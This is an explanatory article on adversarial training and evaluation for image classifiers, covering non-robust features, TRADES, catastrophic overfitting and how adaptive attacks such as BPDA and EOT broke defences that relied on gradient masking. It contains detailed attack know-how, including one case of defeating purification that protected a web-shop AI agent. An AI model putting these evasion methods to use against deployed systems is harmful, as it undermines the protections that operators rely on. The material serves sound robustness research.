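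*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar gap. Penalising large input gradients gave 51.58% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 56.16%. Both methods cut curvature relative to the slope more than a thousandfold. The adversarially trained network was more robust despite having slightly more curvature than the gradient-penalised one, so smoothness is only part of the explanation.

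### Robust and non-robust features

Another explanation, which also accounts for the loss of clean accuracy, concerns the patterns that a network uses. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. The first input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a tiny shift of size η in the direction of the label.

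With 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, each input alone is almost useless for prediction, but a classifier that uses their average is right more than 99% of the time. Averaging shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, a third of the shift. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak input from +0.03 to −0.03, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to below 1%. The attacker can't turn the first input from +1 into −1 with the same budget, so a classifier that uses only that input scores 95% with or without the attack.

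Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier is wrong on a share s of clean inputs in such a task, its robust accuracy is at most 19s, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. They also proved, for one type of linear classifier, that ordinary training ends with below 1% robust accuracy on such a task, while adversarial training reaches 95%.

Real images may not require a choice between accuracy and robustness, since people seem to achieve both when recognising objects. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few MNIST training images, but lowered it with the full training set.

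Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, applied the idea to real images. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

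$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but not reliably under attack. The weak inputs in the artificial task are an example. Ordinary training can use any feature that lowers the loss. In adversarial training, the attack changes non-robust features so that they point to the wrong label, and relying on them raises the loss.

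To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained normally on these images was substantially robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the resulting network had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness.

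In another experiment, they perturbed each image so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then used that class as its label. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" became a training example of a cat. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal ones:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unperturbed images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
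| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes should call test dogs cats. The last row's accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes, suggests that the perturbations contained patterns that also help to classify normal images.

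This could explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Network designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with transferred examples. The same idea would explain why examples made on ordinary networks barely affected the adversarially trained one, which had learned to rely less on the features those examples altered.

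### Criticism of the features account

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and can't teach a new network to classify normal images. They seem to exploit quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

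Other critics interpret the relabelling experiment differently. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on images that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and it still learned to classify normal test images. He concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that when the wrong class is random, the perturbations can also carry some robust features. Ilyas and colleagues answer that this leakage can't explain the last row of the table, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

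It is also still unclear what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small, visible parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help a model learn good general-purpose representations, and disputes that non-robust features do.

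Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make face-recognition networks rely on non-robust features. On one network, this cut the success rate of attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from 84% to 6.5%, but made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. The greater vulnerability fits the features account but isn't independent evidence for it, because Torp and colleagues use low robust accuracy as their measure of reliance on non-robust features.

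The dispute matters less for adversarial training than for theory, because the min-max objective penalises any high-loss point the attack finds, whether a non-robust feature or a quirk of the weights produced it.

### TRADES: choosing the balance

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's robust error, meaning its error rate under attack, into two parts that add up to the total. Natural error is the share of clean images the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean images it gets right that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to change their label within the budget.

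In extreme cases, minimizing natural error can maximize robust error. Suppose inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has no boundaries, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

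Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second term measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. This term doesn't use the true label, so the network can also be trained with it on unlabelled images. The search for the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the term's gradient is zero at the clean image, where the two outputs are equal.

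A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a standard-sized network, 20-step PGD gave these results:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the same range of settings lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier.

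Zhang and colleagues then compared TRADES, with 1/λ = 6, with PGD training on the wide CIFAR-10 network:

| | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.30% | 84.92% |
| Natural error | 12.70% | 15.08% |
| Boundary error found by 20-step PGD | 40.26% | 28.31% |
| Robust accuracy | 47.04% | 56.61% |

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 9.6 points. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

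How to balance accuracy and robustness is still an open problem. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that changing the strength of the perturbations on training images near a decision boundary had very little effect on robustness. If so, adversarial training may give up more clean accuracy than it needs to for the robustness it gains.

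## Why does training against a weak attack fail?

Training on DeepFool examples made a network resist PGD as well, but resistance doesn't always carry over. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. Its accuracy was then 90.3% on clean test images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

The 95.1% is itself a warning sign. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation can't exceed clean accuracy. If accuracy rises under an attack, the attack isn't finding the worst perturbations.

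### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had earlier seen the same thing on ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network, partly on FGSM examples. The trained network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8 out of 255.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the perturbation depends on that label. Because FGSM takes one step from a fixed starting point, the perturbation is also simple and predictable, and the network can learn to recognise the label from it. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it didn't.

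To stop the leak, they trained on a one-step attack that moves towards the class the network rates least likely, which doesn't require the true label. Accuracy under this attack was 73.4% at a budget of 8, which is plausible given 77.3% on clean images. But the network still had almost no resistance to an iterative version of the attack. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

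Leaked labels can't be the whole explanation, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy even when the attack doesn't use the true label. After one-step training, moving an image a short way along the loss gradient could lower the loss, so the attack was pushing images in the wrong direction.

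### How the gradient comes to point the wrong way

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. One-step training replaces the inner maximisation with the FGSM perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y)\big]$$

The perturbation depends on the weights, so this loss can be low either because every allowed perturbation has a low loss or only because FGSM produces a harmless one.

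Suppose an image has one adjustable number and a budget of 1, and the highest loss is always at one end of the allowed range. These are three possible networks:

| Network | Loss at δ = −1 | Loss at δ = 0 | Loss at δ = 1 | Slope at δ = 0 | Loss FGSM finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Upwards | 1.2 |
| Robust | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Upwards | 0.3 |
| Misleading slope | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Slightly downwards | 0.1 |

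The last network is as vulnerable as the first, but a small dip in the loss near the original image makes FGSM step in the wrong direction. Of the three networks, it therefore does best on the training objective. Training doesn't optimize for the dip directly, because each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. But once the weights produce a dip, the loss on FGSM examples is low, so training does little to remove it.

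Tramèr and colleagues found such a surface in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. They measured the cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's, so it hadn't vanished.

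They also tried taking a random step of half the budget before the gradient step, to get away from the misleading region. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
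| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A perturbation from another network did more damage to the adversarially trained network than one computed from the trained network's own gradient. A random first step also worked better against it than a gradient first step, so near these images its gradient was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. Against the ordinary network, the gradient first step worked better.

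### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this problem by taking some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. Updates to the network being trained can't weaken those perturbations. In each batch, their method, ensemble adversarial training, computes one-step examples on either the current network or one of the fixed networks.

Ensemble training worked well against transfer attacks. Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, misclassified 44.4% of images under the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks after ordinary training, 34.5% after one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. The ensemble-trained network misclassified 20.2% of clean images, so the attack added only about seven percentage points.

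It did not solve the white-box problem. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and single-step attacks from a random start succeeded about as often as they had against the network trained on one-step attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues also entered the network in the 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). It came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. They then published the network, which let other entrants attack it directly, and most of the final defences built on it. The team with the best worst-case result randomly altered each image before passing it to this network, and its accuracy fell to 53.6% against the strongest attack. The overall winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against some attacks. High average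 accuracy against other people's attacks was therefore poor evidence of how well a defence would withstand the strongest one.

### Fast adversarial training

One-step training remained attractive because it takes less computation. Training with seven-step PGD takes eight forward and backward passes per batch, including one for the weight update, while FGSM training takes two. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over 20 methods using the same code and a small network, ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996.

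Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, recount how Wong, Rice and Kolter revived the cheap method in 2020. Their fast adversarial training starts from a random perturbation η within the budget, takes one signed step and projects the result back:

$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

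With a random start, the attack computes its gradient at another point in the allowed set, so a dip in the loss beside the original image is no longer enough to make the attack fail. But a network trained against a random-start attack can still be vulnerable to a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own random-start attack, and it was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD.

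Wong and colleagues' work also drew attention to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks during training but keeps its resistance to the one-step attack. Mehouachi and Jabari trained wide CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested them with AutoAttack. They compared FGSM, Wong and colleagues' random start, a 2022 variant called N-FGSM that uses more noise and no projection, and their own method, ℓp-FGSM:

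| Budget | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

Every method loses accuracy as the budget grows because the attacker has more options, but the zeros are a different kind of failure. FGSM training worked at 4/255, where it beat the random start by almost seven points, but gave no robustness at 8/255. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the worst perturbation. The failure doesn't show up in clean accuracy, since the collapsed FGSM network at 8/255 had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.89%.

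The 35.77% for the random start should be treated with some caution. Elsewhere in the same work, Mehouachi and Jabari report 0.00% for this method under 50-step PGD at 8/255. One network is very unlikely to score zero under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack, and the clean accuracies differ too, so the figures probably come from different training runs. Pan and Yao's results also suggest the method is unstable at this budget. It averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, while most methods varied by less than one point.

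The collapse also occurs with larger images. Mehouachi and Jabari quote ImageNet results in which FGSM-trained networks scored 38.21% under PGD at 2/255, 25.86% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

### Inside the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights at short intervals. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Most of the drop took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. These are the measurements at two points 100 batches apart:

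| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine was the only early sign of the collapse, and it began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the accuracy did. A weak test would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

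The falling cosine fits the most common explanation, that the loss stops being close to linear within the budget. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (3, 4) at the image and (4, 3) nearby. Their cosine is 0.96, and both give the same signed step. If the nearby gradient is (4, −3) instead, the cosine is 0 and the signed steps move the second pixel in opposite directions. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign reached 47.99% under AutoAttack, against 37.28% for FGSM training. This supports the explanation better than a correlation could, because GradAlign changes the alignment directly. But it took 5,612 seconds, losing most of the time saved by using one step.

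Mehouachi and Jabari blame gradients that are concentrated in a few pixels. They estimate the effective number of pixels that contribute to a gradient g as

$$\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For four pixels with gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1, this gives 4. For gradients of 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives about 1.06. FGSM moves all four pixels by the full budget in both cases, although a slight change to the image could reverse the sign of a gradient of 0.1. Their method moves pixels with small gradients less:

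$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

At p = 2, this is the one-step ℓ2 attack, and as p grows, it approaches FGSM. The method sets p separately for each image, lower when the gradient is more concentrated.

The effective number of pixels dropped sharply when networks collapsed, but the success of ℓp-FGSM doesn't prove that concentration is the cause. A lower p also makes the perturbation smaller, and smaller training perturbations make a collapse less likely anyway. For example, if all 3,072 gradients of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, p = 32 moves each value by only 78% of ε. The method also doesn't always prevent a collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari report that on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, it collapsed late in training at the setting they had chosen on CIFAR-10.

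*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this account, the network overfits to the training perturbation as if it were such a pattern. This is close to Kurakin and colleagues' original idea that the network recognises the attack's pattern.

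Pan's own explanation is that nothing in the training loss pulled the weights back as they moved toward collapse. Fast training methods often keep a running average of the weights, and this average stayed 44–46% accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. The collapsed weights didn't even have a lower training loss.

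This seems to conflict with the idea that misleading FGSM lowers the training loss, but the two may describe different stages of training. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the standard-sized network's loss on its training attack was 0.0115 after FGSM training and 1.11 after PGD training. The weights could drift into the collapsed region without raising the training loss, then reach a much lower loss further on.

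### Cheaper training that holds up

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that had the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which is why FGSM training scored 37.28% in their benchmark instead of zero. But the saved network was only partly trained, and its clean accuracy was just 69.17%.

Better one-step methods come close to multi-step training. The best one in Pan and Yao's benchmark took less than half as long as PGD training with averaged weights and reached 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for the PGD training. Many of these methods penalise differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the perturbed image. When Mehouachi and Jabari added such a penalty and a noisy start to ℓp-FGSM, its accuracy in the same benchmark rose from 46.77% to 49.62%. With an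 ordinary FGSM step in the same setup, one run in three collapsed.

To prevent collapse, Pan proposed in November 2026 replacing the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this reset and in none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half as long as PGD training.

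The evidence for the reset itself is thin, because it triggered in only one of those four runs. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result also depends heavily on timing. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the run that needed the reset ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, because its running average eventually drifts too.

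### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower-developing problem called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. As training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. The gap between the two accuracies can become very large, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network.

In robust overfitting, the training attack succeeds more and more often on test images. In catastrophic overfitting, it fails on both training and test images, and only a stronger attack reveals that the network is vulnerable. A stronger training attack can therefore prevent catastrophic overfitting, but it doesn't stop a network from fitting its training images too closely.

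Early stopping helps here as well, provided that the attack on the held-out images is strong enough. Averaging the weights is another remedy. Pan and Yao report these AutoAttack results for PGD training at 8/255:

| Dataset | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% |

Some of the gain may not come from reduced overfitting. Averaging also lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets, by three points on CIFAR-10. One-step methods that avoid a collapse can still overfit slowly. Over 200 epochs, the performance of ℓp-FGSM declined gradually on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend early stopping and a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles.

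### What the training attack has to do

Adversarial training produces resistance that carries over to other attacks only if the training attack keeps finding perturbations with nearly the highest loss as the weights change. FGSM can do this at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and fail at 8/255 on the same dataset, so whether an attack is strong enough depends on the budget and on the shape of the loss at that point in training.

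Training with an attack that takes several steps from a random start makes failure less likely, because the attack no longer relies on a single slope that may be misleading. But *SORA* (2026) reports that catastrophic overfitting can also occur in multi-step training, though it is more common with one step. A developer can check for it by regularly running a much longer PGD attack, with restarts, on held-out images. If the longer attack finds far higher losses than the training attack, the network is learning to resist perturbations that are no longer the most harmful.

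## Why have so many other defences looked robust and then failed?

The misleading gradients that FGSM training can produce are one form of gradient masking. Many other defences have also masked their gradients, often without their designers noticing, and so appeared robust in tests.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what a network learns in training. They describe three kinds, each with its own counter-method. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful slope. Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, which shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

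### Shattered gradients: thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the k-th entry is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity of neural networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

Raising the value from 0.68 to 0.69 changes no entry, so the slope is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this as follows:

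1. Run the image through the real defence, including the encoding, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient for each entry of the code.
3. For the last stretch, from the entries back to the pixel, use the slope of a smooth substitute, min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). At 0.68, this has a slope of 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the other four.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the result, and repeat.

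If the gradients for the first six entries add up to a positive number, the attack raises the pixel value. Three steps of 0.01 take it to 0.71, and the seventh entry switches to 1. The gradient is approximate, but usually good enough over many steps. The substitute is used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective, presumably because it was then attacking a different network.

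On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the network was 50% accurate under the designers' own attack and 0% accurate under BPDA. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 30%. That is worse than PGD training without the encoding, because the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack.

For a defence that changes an image only slightly, the substitute can be a function that returns its input. This was enough to defeat JPEG compression in 2018, but people still try it as a defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it as protection for an AI agent that views web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA.

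### Stochastic gradients: random resizing

Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each 299-by-299 ImageNet picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placing it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. The attacker doesn't know which of the 12,528 combinations of size and position the defence will use.

Suppose that under four equally likely combinations, the gradient for one pixel is 3, −1, 2 and −2. An attack that looks at one combination steps the wrong way half the time, although the average, 0.5, shows that raising the pixel helps. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average:

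$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(\theta,\,t(x),\,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,t_k(x),\,y)$$

At every step, the attacker draws n new random transformations t, computes the gradient through each, averages them and takes a PGD step.

Xie and colleagues had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to cover all 12,528 combinations, since a fresh sample at each step estimates the average well enough. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

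### Vanishing gradients: a purification loop

A purification defence tries to clean an image before classifying it. Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, uses a generator network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an input x, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only normal digits, the perturbation should disappear.

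An attacker must work back through every step of that search to get the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each of 200 steps would leave less than a billionth of it, while multiplying by 1.1 would make it about 190 million times larger. When the designers ran a Carlini-Wagner attack through the search, with no limit on perturbation size, it succeeded on at most 30% of images.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching over z directly:

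$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(G(z))$$

As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, f is low when the classifier's label is wrong. The attacker starts from the generator input z whose output G(z) is closest to the original image x, then adjusts z until G(z) still resembles x but gets the wrong label. Each gradient passes through the generator only once. A perfect purifier would not change the resulting image, because the generator can produce it. Athalye and colleagues found such an image for every original, with perturbations less than 1.5 times as large as those needed without the defence.

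This refutes the idea behind Defense-GAN but doesn't break its implementation. Its search is imperfect and tends to turn these pictures into different ones, so the attack fails. BPDA worked better, but still left the classifier with 55% accuracy.

### Nine defences from one conference

These examples come from a case study of ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof:

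| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG | ImageNet | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
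| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The count is slightly harsh, because the designers of local intrinsic dimensionality, a method for detecting adversarial examples, said they hadn't intended it as a defence.

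The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031, which is within what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Cascade training kept 15% at half that budget, close to the 16% its designers reported. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network made it no more robust than PGD training alone.

### Four warning signs

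Athalye and colleagues list four results that suggest masked gradients. One is that a one-step attack beats an iterative attack. An iterative attack can change direction after each step, so if it does worse despite having enough steps, it has probably got stuck.

Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients, so the white-box attack should do at least as much damage. The original paper on thermometer encoding reported that the adversarially trained version was 80% accurate under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another network.

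An attack with no limit on the perturbation should also succeed every time, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Defense-GAN failed this test. Finally, random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If 100,000 random tries do better than PGD, the gradients are not helping the attack.

Every gradient-masking defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these signs, but a defence that shows none of them isn't necessarily robust.

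### Defences that had been tested adaptively

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. The ICLR 2018 study made such attacks an expected part of any evaluation. By 2020, nearly every new defence came with one, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017.

Defences have failed even after being tested with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes new attacks by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry that substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

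One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss is a series of flat steps with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives no information beyond the current step. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps and used transfer attacks as their black-box test.

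Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image before each step, which smooths out the jumps and shows the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needs about two million gradients per image, which makes it slow but doesn't make the defence robust. As with thermometer encoding, the added defence had ruined the adversarial training.

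*The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, failed for a different reason. It detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and measuring how far the predicted class's lead over the other logits drops. For an ordinary picture, for example, the lead might drop from 5 to 4. For a PGD example, it might start at 30, because PGD keeps increasing the network's confidence in the wrong label, and drop to 12. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, so the lead might drop from 0.1 to −3. A detector that rejects any drop above 2 catches both attacks.

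An attacker can aim between these extremes. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to make the adversarial example's logits match that image's logits. The designers had reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples, but their detector caught 17% of the new ones, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over noise with EOT, the detector caught none. The designers had tried EOT too, but they combined it with the usual PGD objective, which still produced examples classified with suspiciously high confidence.

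Some of the other problems were almost trivial. One defence passed its outputs through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically. The rounding errors distorted the gradients, and removing both functions broke the defence. Another defence was so random that it misclassified an unchanged image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

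Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques. Their designers had often copied an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence but had not adjusted it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### A more recent case

The same thing happened to "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax that limits the influence of any one layer. Attacks on it also produced perturbations that looked like the target class, as is common in robust networks, so its gradients seemed sound.

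Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, added known techniques one at a time, on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same with a different loss, more steps and more EOT samples | 11.3% |

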